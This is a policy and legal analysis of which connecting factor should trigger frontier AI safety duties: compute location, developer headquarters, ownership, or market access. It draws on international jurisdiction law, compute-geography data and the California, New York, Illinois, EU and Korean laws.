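# Where frontier AI safety duties should attach: the location of compute, the developer's headquarters, or its ultimate owner

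## The question, and the law of jurisdiction it rests on

Frontier AI safety duties are legal obligations on the companies that train the most capable AI models. A typical law requires these companies to publish a framework explaining how they manage severe risks, report serious incidents to a public authority, or submit their models to outside testing. Companies first did most of these things voluntarily. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. They wrote that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of it law. New York's RAISE Act is one such law.

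A company can adopt a voluntary framework without anyone deciding which country it belongs to, but legislators have to define who owes a legal duty. California and New York do this partly by scale, defining a frontier developer as a company that trains AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Scale alone would cover every such company in the world, so the law also needs a connecting factor, meaning a link of place, nationality, ownership or market that brings the company within the state's jurisdiction.

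It is hard to decide where safety duties should attach because a frontier developer has links to many countries. It may be registered in one country and run from headquarters in another. Its largest shareholder may be a foreign fund. It may rent its compute (the chips and data centres on which models are trained and run) from a company in yet another country, and it probably sells to customers nearly everywhere. Which of these links should carry the duty is mostly a question of policy, but international law sets some limits, which differ depending on whether a state is making a rule or enforcing it.

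### Making a rule and making it bite

Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make a rule for someone. Jurisdiction to enforce is its legal and practical power to compel compliance with that rule, for example by searching an office, seizing equipment or collecting a fine. Kamminga's encyclopedia entry *Extraterritoriality* (2020) adds jurisdiction to adjudicate, which is the authority, normally exercised by courts, to decide competing claims.

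The limits on enforcement are much tighter. A state's officials may not carry out police work in another state's territory without that state's consent, as the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, noted in its 2006 yearbook. *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes enforcement as still "strictly territorial". Suppose a legislature orders every frontier developer with customers in the country to report serious incidents, and a foreign developer ignores the order. Inspectors cannot fly to its headquarters and copy its logs, but the state can fine a local subsidiary, freeze a local bank account, or stop the company selling in the country. The rule's force therefore depends a good deal on what the developer keeps, or wants, inside the country.

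According to the International Law Commission, a state can validly enforce a law only if it had the authority to make it. The authority to make a law does not depend on the power to enforce it, and states often make rules for people they have little prospect of catching.

The traditional starting point for how far a state may regulate people and events abroad is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and France objected when Turkey prosecuted a French officer. The Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found for Turkey on its president's casting vote. It wrote that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to events abroad. Read literally, that would let a state regulate anything that no specific rule forbids it to regulate.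 Kamminga rejects this reading because states do not behave as if it were the law, and concludes that a state needs a sufficient connection with what it regulates. The Opinio Juris post reaches the same conclusion but calls the requirement a "genuine connection". A model's danger to the world at large would therefore probably not, by itself, entitle every state to regulate the company that trained it.

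### Territory, nationality and effects

Lawyers recognise a handful of standard connections, and most regulation of business relies on three of them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the law, sets out all three in a single provision.

Territory is the least contested basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate people and things present within its borders, and conduct that takes place there "wholly or in substantial part". Under that wording, if engineers in one country direct a training run on chips in another, both countries can plausibly claim territorial jurisdiction over the training.

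Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its nationals wherever they act, and both Kamminga and the International Law Commission count companies as nationals. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* gives the example of the US law against bribing foreign officials. That law applies to US citizens and residents, and to any business that has its principal place of business in the United States or was organised under US law. Either headquarters or registration in the United States is therefore enough to bring a company under the law.

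Territorial and nationality jurisdiction over the same hardware often belong to different states. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, so the United States may have a nationality claim on a large part of the computing power that other states host. This estimate is rough because about half of the projects had no identifiable operator and they used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. They also warn that a legal claim over a data centre does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates.

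States have argued most about the effects ground, which covers conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, which Kamminga quotes, a US court held that "any state may impose liabilities, even upon persons not within its allegiance", for foreign conduct with harmful consequences inside its borders. Competition authorities have relied on the idea ever since. In 2001 the European Commission stopped the merger of two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell. Its authority depended on their turnover, regardless of where the companies came from. Turnover had to exceed €5 billion worldwide for the two together and €250 million within the European Community for each.

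Safety duties fit this ground a little awkwardly. The *Restatement (Third)* extends it to conduct that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect. The newer *Restatement (Fourth)*, as reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page from an open legal casebook, covers only conduct "that has" such an effect. A duty to test a model is meant to apply before anything goes wrong, and a developer that fails to test seldom intends the resulting harm. A state where people already use the model can point to a present effect, but one that only fears what the model might do has a harder case to make. It might rely instead on the protective principle, under which states punish foreign acts against their security, such as espionage and counterfeiting. Kamminga notes that nobody disputes the principle's existence, but that the conditions for using it are poorly defined.

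None of this yields a clear test. Kamminga calls it "far too simplistic" to treat a law as valid merely because it fits one of the standard grounds, and observes that governments pick whichever ground suits their policy. The Transnational Litigation Blog primer takes a more permissive view. It says that international law permits a great deal of regulation across borders, that several states will often have authority over the same conduct, and that no rule of customary law ranks their claims. The third edition of the American restatement treated international law as requiring a state to weigh its interest against those of other states, but the fourth dropped the requirement because state practice did not support it.

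In the United States, the tighter limits come from domestic law. Federal courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has clearly indicated that it does. Without such an indication, the relevant conduct must take place in the United States, as the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *Abitron* (2023). The federal presumption does not govern state statutes, such as the California and New York laws. Some states have adopted their own presumption, and others have refused to. Drafters who want a safety duty to reach a developer abroad would do well to say so in the statute.

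### How a company gets a nationality

A person usually acquires a nationality by birth or naturalisation, but a company has no birthplace, and its founders, managers and shareholders may come from different countries. The best-known ruling on how to determine a company's nationality is *Barcelona Traction*, from the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states.

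The dispute in ICJ (1970) concerned an electricity company incorporated in Canada, with its registered office there and subsidiaries in Spain. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and others then bought up the group's assets. Belgium sued Spain, claiming that Belgians held 88% of the company's capital, with more than 75% held by a single Belgian company. It sought 88% of the company's net value, which it estimated at 88.6 million dollars. The Court held that Belgium had no right to bring the claim.

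The Court began by distinguishing a company's rights from those of its shareholders. When someone wrongs the company, the shareholders may lose money, but the rights infringed are the company's. The Court therefore had to decide which state could bring a claim on the company's behalf. It applied the traditional rule, which gives that right to the state under whose law the company was incorporated and in whose territory it has its registered office. It acknowledged that some governments will protect a company only if its management or centre of control is in their country, or if their nationals own a substantial part of it, but found that no such test of "genuine connection" had won general acceptance. Canada had stopped pressing the company's case years earlier, but a state may drop a claim without passing it on to the shareholders' state.

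Three features of the case limit what it can settle about AI companies. First, Barcelona Traction had been Canadian for more than 50 years, kept its accounts and share registers in Canada and had held board meetings there for many years, so the Court never had to decide what happens when registration is a company's only tie to a country. Second, the judgment concerns diplomatic protection, a state's right to bring an international claim on behalf of its nationals, and leaves open who may regulate them. A "genuine connection" is the usual test for whether a state may make a rule, but the Court declined to adopt it as a test for which state may protect a company. Third, the Court accepted that judges sometimes "lift the corporate veil", disregarding the company to reach the people behind it. Its examples include fraud, the protection of creditors and the evasion of legal obligations. It also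 noted that wartime laws on enemy property had disregarded companies to reach their owners.

China's response to the acquisition of Manus, a general-purpose AI agent, shows how far a government may go beyond registration. Engineers at a Beijing company reportedly developed the early version of Manus. A Singapore company came to operate it, and in mid-2025 the headquarters and core team moved to Singapore too. In December 2025 Manus announced it was joining the American company Meta. On 27 April 2026 China prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

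The Chinese decision gives no reasons, but a Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal directory Chambers and Partners has tried to reconstruct them. The decision refers to the acquisition of the Manus "project", without mentioning shares in any particular company. On the lawyer's reading, the authorities treated the product, technology and team as a single project that began in China, regardless of which companies later held it. The legal basis was then territorial, because the early research had taken place in China. China's practical leverage was also territorial, because it could act against companies and activities within its borders. By August 2026 Manus was telling users that it was separating from Meta. Moving its registration and headquarters abroad had not put the company out of China's reach. However, this was a security review of a foreign investment, and a government might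 hesitate to claim such broad jurisdiction for a duty to publish a safety framework.

### An example group

Real corporate groups are complicated and their ownership is often confidential, so an invented one makes it easier to compare connecting factors. Devco, headquartered in country D, trains a frontier model. Holdco, a holding company, owns 60% of Devco, and Cloudco, a cloud computing company, owns the other 40%. The rest of the group, and the ground for jurisdiction that each country could most easily rely on, are as follows.

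| Who or what | Country | Role in the group | Most obvious ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | A | Holds 60% of the shares and 30% of the votes in Holdco | Nationality, over Fund |
| Founders | B | Hold 15% of the shares and 55% of the votes in Holdco | Nationality, over the founders |
| Dispersed investors | Various | Hold 25% of the shares and 15% of the votes in Holdco | Nationality, over each investor |
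| Holdco | C (registered) | Owns 60% of Devco | Nationality, over Holdco |
| Devco | D (headquarters) | Trains the model | Territory, and perhaps nationality |
| Cloudco | B | Owns 40% of Devco and the data centre in E | Nationality, over Cloudco |
| Data centre | E | Devco rents chips here | Territory |
| Customers | F | Use the model | Effects, and territory over sales |

Fund has put up most of Holdco's capital, but the founders can outvote everyone else combined, as happens in companies that issue some shares with extra votes. The ultimate owner would therefore be Fund under a law that set the threshold at half the shares, but the founders if the threshold were half the votes. Country B is connected to Devco in two ways, through the founders' votes and through Cloudco, which is both a large shareholder in Devco and its landlord. The example doesn't specify where Devco is registered. It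 could be in D, in C alongside its parent, or somewhere else, and under the *Barcelona Traction* rule the place of registration would determine its nationality.

As the last column shows, Country A's nationality claim is over Fund. It does not automatically extend to Devco, a separate company two steps down the chain with its headquarters in another country.

### Two jobs for ownership

That gap between owner and company is why "regulate by ownership" can mean two quite different things.

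Legislators can use ownership to decide whether a law covers a developer. The duty then falls on Devco, not on its owners. US employment law, for example, protects American citizens who work abroad from discrimination, but exempts foreign employers that no US company controls. A law can also cover a company because its owners are foreign. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's American business to be sold or excluded from the US market because the Chinese-founded group ByteDance controlled it.

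Or they can make the owner itself answerable, so that Fund, Holdco or the founders must act or pay because of what Devco does. The United States also did this in the TikTok dispute. In August 2020, after a security review, it ordered ByteDance, the parent, to divest the assets and user data of TikTok's American business.

Country A has a stronger legal basis for imposing a duty on Fund than on Devco. Fund is A's own national, which makes jurisdiction about as secure as it gets, and A can collect a fine at home. But with 30% of the votes in Holdco, Fund cannot make Devco test a model or publish anything, so it would have no means of fulfilling a duty to ensure Devco's compliance. Devco could comply with a duty imposed on it directly, but A would then have to argue that a shareholder's nationality is enough of a connection to regulate a company run from D, despite the default rule that a company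 is legally separate from its shareholders. A's inspectors would also still need permission to enter D.

A statute can use ownership for either purpose without the other. Country B could cover Devco because of the founders' votes but impose no duties on the founders. Country F could cover Devco because of its customers, regardless of who owns it, and still make Holdco liable for a fine that Devco fails to pay.

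## Where the compute is located

Of all the countries in the example group, E has the most straightforward claim on Devco's training run. The chips are on its soil, so it doesn't need to work out who owns whom. The argument for attaching safety duties there, at the data centre, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre.
2. Data centres of that size are few, visible and hard to move.
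3. The host state can inspect them or cut them off.
4. So the host state can enforce duties attached to them.

A rough calculation supports the first premise. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2023 and that analysts now use as a unit of AI compute, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At the lower rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Developers also have reason to keep increasing the compute they use. Bengio and colleagues report that more computing power in initial training still improves models, and that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

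A legal threshold stays fixed, however, while data centres grow. According to *AI data centers*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site under construction that should hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028. On the same assumptions, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 14 hours. So the premise is fairly safe for the most capable models of the day, but it gets weaker every year for models that only just cross the threshold, because more sites will be large enough to train them.

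There is good evidence that big data centres are few and visible, at least outside China. Epoch AI finds them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and uses building permits to study them. By September 2026 it had covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. It estimates that a set of 99 sites has a total power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Power use on this scale is hard to hide. But only three of the 86 sites are Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the data, attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify, and the US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing systems as lower bounds. These gaps in public data matter less to the host state, which knows what it has connected to its own grid, than to other states that want to check whether the host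 is enforcing safety duties.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, estimated that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. In its model, where companies build depends mainly on how quickly they can get power, and energy prices and tax incentives are secondary. A developer with a working site therefore has a strong reason to stay. A reporting duty that takes a few weeks of staff time probably wouldn't drive data centres abroad, but a licensing procedure that held up construction for a year might.

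### Compute providers as intermediaries

The third premise needs qualification. A host state can send inspectors into a data centre on its territory or disconnect it from the grid. But the inspectors cannot see what the chips are doing, so they depend on someone to tell them.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed giving regulatory duties to compute providers, the companies that own and operate data centres. They compared these providers with airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and with banks, which have similar duties to prevent money laundering. A compute provider would protect the models at its site from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers report about themselves, and cut off those who break the rules. The scheme would also cover developers that run their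 own data centres, so that they could not avoid the rules by calling their use internal.

Providers already hold billing data and some technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues judged that this was probably enough to recognise a large training run and estimate how many operations it used. A provider could not tell what data a customer trained on, or whether they had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. The researchers hoped that further work would let customers prove these facts without revealing their secrets.

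The duties attached to the location of compute should be ones that the host state can readily enforce there. The data centre is a good place to enforce a duty to report every training run above 10^26 operations, but a poor place to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. To check that, the host state would have to threaten to cut off the chips until the developer opened its files, which is a drastic response to a minor breach such as a late document.

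The proposal by Heim and colleagues built on Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, under which the US government had begun to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report their training of highly capable models. It called for similar checks on domestic customers. American lawmakers have since mostly moved away from placing duties on compute providers. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a large model, and to be able to shut down whatever those customers were running, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The law California passed later in 2025 and New York's RAISE Act both place their safety duties on the developer.

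In their proposal, Heim and colleagues also focus more on the legal entity that owns and operates the data centre than on the physical site. In the example group, country B could therefore order its national, Cloudco, to keep records on the data centre in E, even if E had no such rule. Richardson and colleagues develop this idea, presenting American operators as a way for the United States to regulate chips already installed abroad.

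### Where the chips are and who owns them

A compute-based duty gives power to the states that host compute, and most states host very little. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins published the first map of public cloud chips in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They argued that a state can impose its rules more easily on compute within its territory, and that this could help states that have neither frontier developers nor a market that developers care about. They used the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud companies to list every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres that customers can choose by location.

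The survey found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries as of October 2023, which left most countries with none. Only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the AI chips it tracked. Nine offered the H100, then the most powerful, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The survey called countries with chips suited to training "Compute North" and those with older chips, better suited to running finished models, "Compute South". Its method counts regions, not the chips in each, so China ranked ahead of the United States by 27 regions to 22 even though most Chinese regions relied on a chip from 2017. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* uses the same method to track its member countries, and gives the enforcement of standards as one reason why location matters.

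*人工智能计算主权*, the Chinese edition of a 2025 follow-up paper on AI compute sovereignty by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separately covers where the compute is located, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. The study included nine cloud companies, three of them European. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the results. Of 225 cloud regions, 132 had AI chips. These regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips for training. The United States had 26 of these regions, China 22 and the EU 27. Nvidia supplied most of the chips. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres on their own territory run by their own cloud companies.

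The distribution is far more lopsided when measured by computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute at 78% for the first half of 2026. China's share would be 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are weaker models.

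Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. For the United States, then, attaching duties by location or by ownership would have much the same result.

Outside the United States, the location of compute and the home country of its operator often differ. In Richardson and colleagues' data, which run to the third quarter of 2024, American companies operated 56% by value of the foreign projects with reported AI uses. Domestic operators accounted for only 11% of the value of all foreign projects, though another 36% had no identifiable operator. In 26 countries, American companies were behind all the investment that could be linked to an operator. Adding the 54% of world capacity located in the United States to 48% of the remainder, the researchers estimated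 that American law could apply in some way to about 76% of the world's compute. Using Epoch AI's 72% for the American share of capacity and the 56% for AI projects gives nearly 88%, but this is only a rough guide because it mixes two datasets and probably understates Chinese operators.

Cloud companies now sell governments "sovereign" services that keep hardware and data in their own countries. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer, finds that these services increase domestic control, but often change how a country depends on foreign providers without ending that dependence.

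The owner of the chips is often not the developer either. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. At the New Mexico site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Most other compute is not used for frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A duty on data centres therefore needs a filter, such as the size of the training run, or it will burden many companies it was not meant to cover.

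### Ways around the host state

Suppose country E imposes strict duties on any frontier training within its borders. Devco could avoid them in several ways, some better than others.

Devco can rent compute in another country. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders", and Lennart Heim notes in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of US export controls, that customers can use computers remotely and don't need them on site. American controls kept the best chips out of China but left Chinese companies largely free to rent the same chips in other countries. A US rule of November 2026 addresses this gap with a test based on who the customer is. Remote access lets Devco choose which country hosts its compute, although E still controls the chips in E. The choice of countries is also growing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more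 in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, though it adds that projects this large are more likely to fail there than in the United States or Europe.

Devco could also split the training between sites. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations divided equally among three countries uses 4 × 10^25 in each, so no host would have a run above the threshold. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres. Spreading a run over continents is harder, because the chips must keep exchanging results over slow connections. The start-up Prime Intellect did so in 2024 with a 10-billion-parameter model, but that run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Drafters can mostly solve this by counting the whole run, wherever it takes place. E would then need figures from Devco or the other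 hosts, because it could not measure the whole run from the compute in E alone.

Devco could also move in the middle of a training run, because developers regularly save their progress and can resume from a saved copy on other hardware. But it might not find another 32,000 free chips at short notice.

Chips also move, sometimes illegally. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the lower figure would be enough for about nine simultaneous training runs at the threshold, if someone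 could gather the chips in suitable data centres.

The hardest problem for the compute test comes after training, because a finished model is a file that can be sent abroad. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. Devco can then run it in any country with adequate chips, including many in the Compute South. The training host is still well placed to enforce a duty to test a model before training it further, or to report a run. But if the duty concerns how people use the model, or incidents that happen a year later, the host may have no remaining connection to the model beyond having hosted its training.

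The more technical of the two main replies is to check where chips are. A chip can answer a coded message from a server at a known place, and the delay sets a limit on its distance. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on advanced chips exported from the United States. Such checks would help against smuggling but would do little about renting, since a chip can be where it should be while its user is on another continent.

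The other reply is for host states to adopt the same rules, so that Devco gains nothing by moving. Heim and colleagues thought their scheme depended on this, because AI work would otherwise migrate to places with less oversight. With nearly three-quarters of recent compute in the United States, agreement among a few governments would cover most of the world's capacity. However, countries trying to attract data centres have an incentive to stay out, and a small share of world compute is already enough for a training run that reaches the threshold.

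### The location tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to regulate AI by location was a US export control. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies and partners, among them Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan | Few limits |
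| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A national cap, roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years, with larger allowances for approved buyers |
| Bottom | Mainly countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia | A near-total ban |

The rule reached beyond American territory because the United States controlled the supply of chips. Buyers who wanted approved status had to meet security standards at their data centres, so the rule attached duties to the location of compute. Large American cloud companies with that status would have had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country.

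Even so, location alone did not qualify a company for the top tier. The company and its ultimate parent also had to be headquartered in a qualifying country, so a Chinese-owned data centre in Germany would not have received Germany's treatment. Without that condition, a buyer could have qualified by renting a building there.

The tiers immediately caused diplomatic trouble. Ten EU member states were in the top tier and 17 in the middle one, even though goods are supposed to move freely within the EU's single market. Nvidia and other American companies objected that customers would turn to foreign suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by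 demoting them to a second tier. Because companies never had to comply with the rule, its withdrawal is evidence about the politics of location tiers but little evidence of whether they would have worked.

### What country E can reach

In the example group, E can require Cloudco to identify Devco, log its use of the chips and report any run above the threshold. E can also send inspectors to the site and turn off the power if Cloudco refuses to cooperate.

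E cannot reach the people who decide what Devco trains, because Devco's managers work in D and the founders who control Holdco are nationals of B. If E wants Devco's test results, it has to bargain for them, and its only leverage is access to the chips. That leverage is strong in the middle of a training run, when Devco has already spent months and a great deal of money. E loses most of it when the run ends, because Devco can then copy the model to D and let the lease expire.

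## Where the model is offered or used

Country F's connection to Devco begins when training is over and people in F start using the model, at about the time country E's connection weakens. Legislators have mostly relied on the kind of connection F has. New York, Illinois, the European Union and South Korea all have laws whose reach depends mainly on whether a model is available or used in their territory, regardless of where the chips are or who owns the developer.

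### How the laws define their reach

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the clearest wording. It applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". To deploy a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Selling access to one bank in Manhattan would therefore count, but lending the model to an outside testing laboratory would not. The Act leaves "operating" undefined, but in ordinary English the word would cover a model that a developer runs only for its own staff in a New York office. The Act also covers models developed partly in the state, wherever they are offered or used, and a few researchers working there might be enough to meet that test.

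The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, has no comparable clause. Its definition of a frontier developer, a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, does not mention California. Read literally, it would cover a developer in Seoul with no Californian users. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because California is one of the states that presume their statutes do not apply to conduct elsewhere. The omission makes little difference to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in California, but foreign developers cannot be sure whether the law covers them.

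Illinois followed in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as covering developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. In the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, those words appear only in the section requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement. The bill's definition of a frontier developer, like California's, has no territorial limit.

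American states have some constitutional room for laws of this kind. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. The Court refused to strike down the law merely because it changed how people did business elsewhere. A duty triggered by offering a model to New Yorkers looks similar. A duty covering what a developer does with an unreleased model in another state would be harder to defend on this basis.

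Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. The strictest duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 2 also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that people use in the EU, but this provision mentions only systems, meaning finished applications, and not general-purpose models.

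As written, South Korea's AI Basic Act goes further because it applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. This is close to the effects ground for jurisdiction in international law.

| Law | In force | Must a foreign developer appoint a local representative? | Maximum fine for breaking the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
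| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No, but large developers must name contacts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In stages, from 1 January 2027 | No, but large developers must name contacts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Yes, with an exception for some open-source models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
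| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Yes, above certain size thresholds | 30 million won, roughly $20,000 |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amendments that gave it its final form on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated team to enforce the law on 17 November and that large developers can already register.

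The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a simplification package proposed in November 2025, was mainly about postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, which are separate from those on general-purpose models. The Commission did not propose to exempt foreign providers of general-purpose models from the Act or from the duty to appoint a representative.

### Federal pre-emption

The American state laws could be short-lived, because Congress can override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A narrower bipartisan draft, released in June 2026, would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how companies distribute and offer AI. The laws in New York, California and Illinois regulate both. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis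 by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum that also reports the Senate vote, expected the draft to affect those three laws most, since their duties are largely about development even where deployment triggers them.

In July, one of the draft's two sponsors published a summary of another bill, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and it names the three state laws as its targets. It would replace them with a federal law covering any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model. That would include a foreign developer with American customers, whichever state those customers lived in. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would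 also override state AI laws.

None of these proposals has become law. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, but they think a federal standard could follow once Democrats take control of both chambers in January. A federal law would change who enforces the duties, but under the July wording, whether they apply would still depend largely on commerce with Americans.

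### Why market access is attractive to legislators

The case for attaching safety duties where a model is offered or used begins with the cost of training frontier models, which is so high that developers need customers in many countries to cover it. A state decides who may do business on its territory, so it can make safety duties a condition of selling there. A developer will accept those duties as long as complying costs less than the sales are worth.

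None of this depends on ownership. F does not have to find out that the founders outvote Fund in Holdco or work out what that implies. If the founders sold their shares to someone in another country, or Holdco moved its registration, Devco's duties in F would not change. Competition authorities already work this way, as in the General Electric and Honeywell merger.

There is some evidence that the threat of losing a market influences AI companies. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy notices and controls, and restored the service about four weeks later. However, Italy was applying EU-wide privacy rules, so OpenAI could expect similar orders from other EU countries. A small country acting alone would have less leverage.

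Regulating through market access also requires a credible threat of exclusion, and New York's is weak. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the specific penalty for deploying without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A year of daily fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. New York uses its market to define who owes the duties but relies on modest fines to enforce them. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

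### Models used only inside the company

Suppose Devco trains its most capable model and never sells it. Its engineers use it to write code and help build the next model. Someone could still steal the model, or Devco could lose control of it, but a government could not withhold market access because the model has no customers.

This is a gap in the EU Act. Duties on general-purpose models begin when the provider places the model on the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, the duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts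 interpret a law but cannot create a duty by themselves, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could apply these duties to a model that its developer never released.

Some American states regulate internal use directly. In New York, a large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts. California and Illinois have similar requirements. All frontier developers in New York, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, even if it happened during internal use.

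These duties leave much of the gap open. Developers send the quarterly summaries to a state office in confidence, and the public cannot obtain them under freedom of information law. A developer must publish the transparency report only when it deploys a model. New York gave its new office no express power to halt internal use, even if a summary is alarming. A developer with annual revenue below $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, does not have to file summaries, even if it has used investors' money to train a very capable model.

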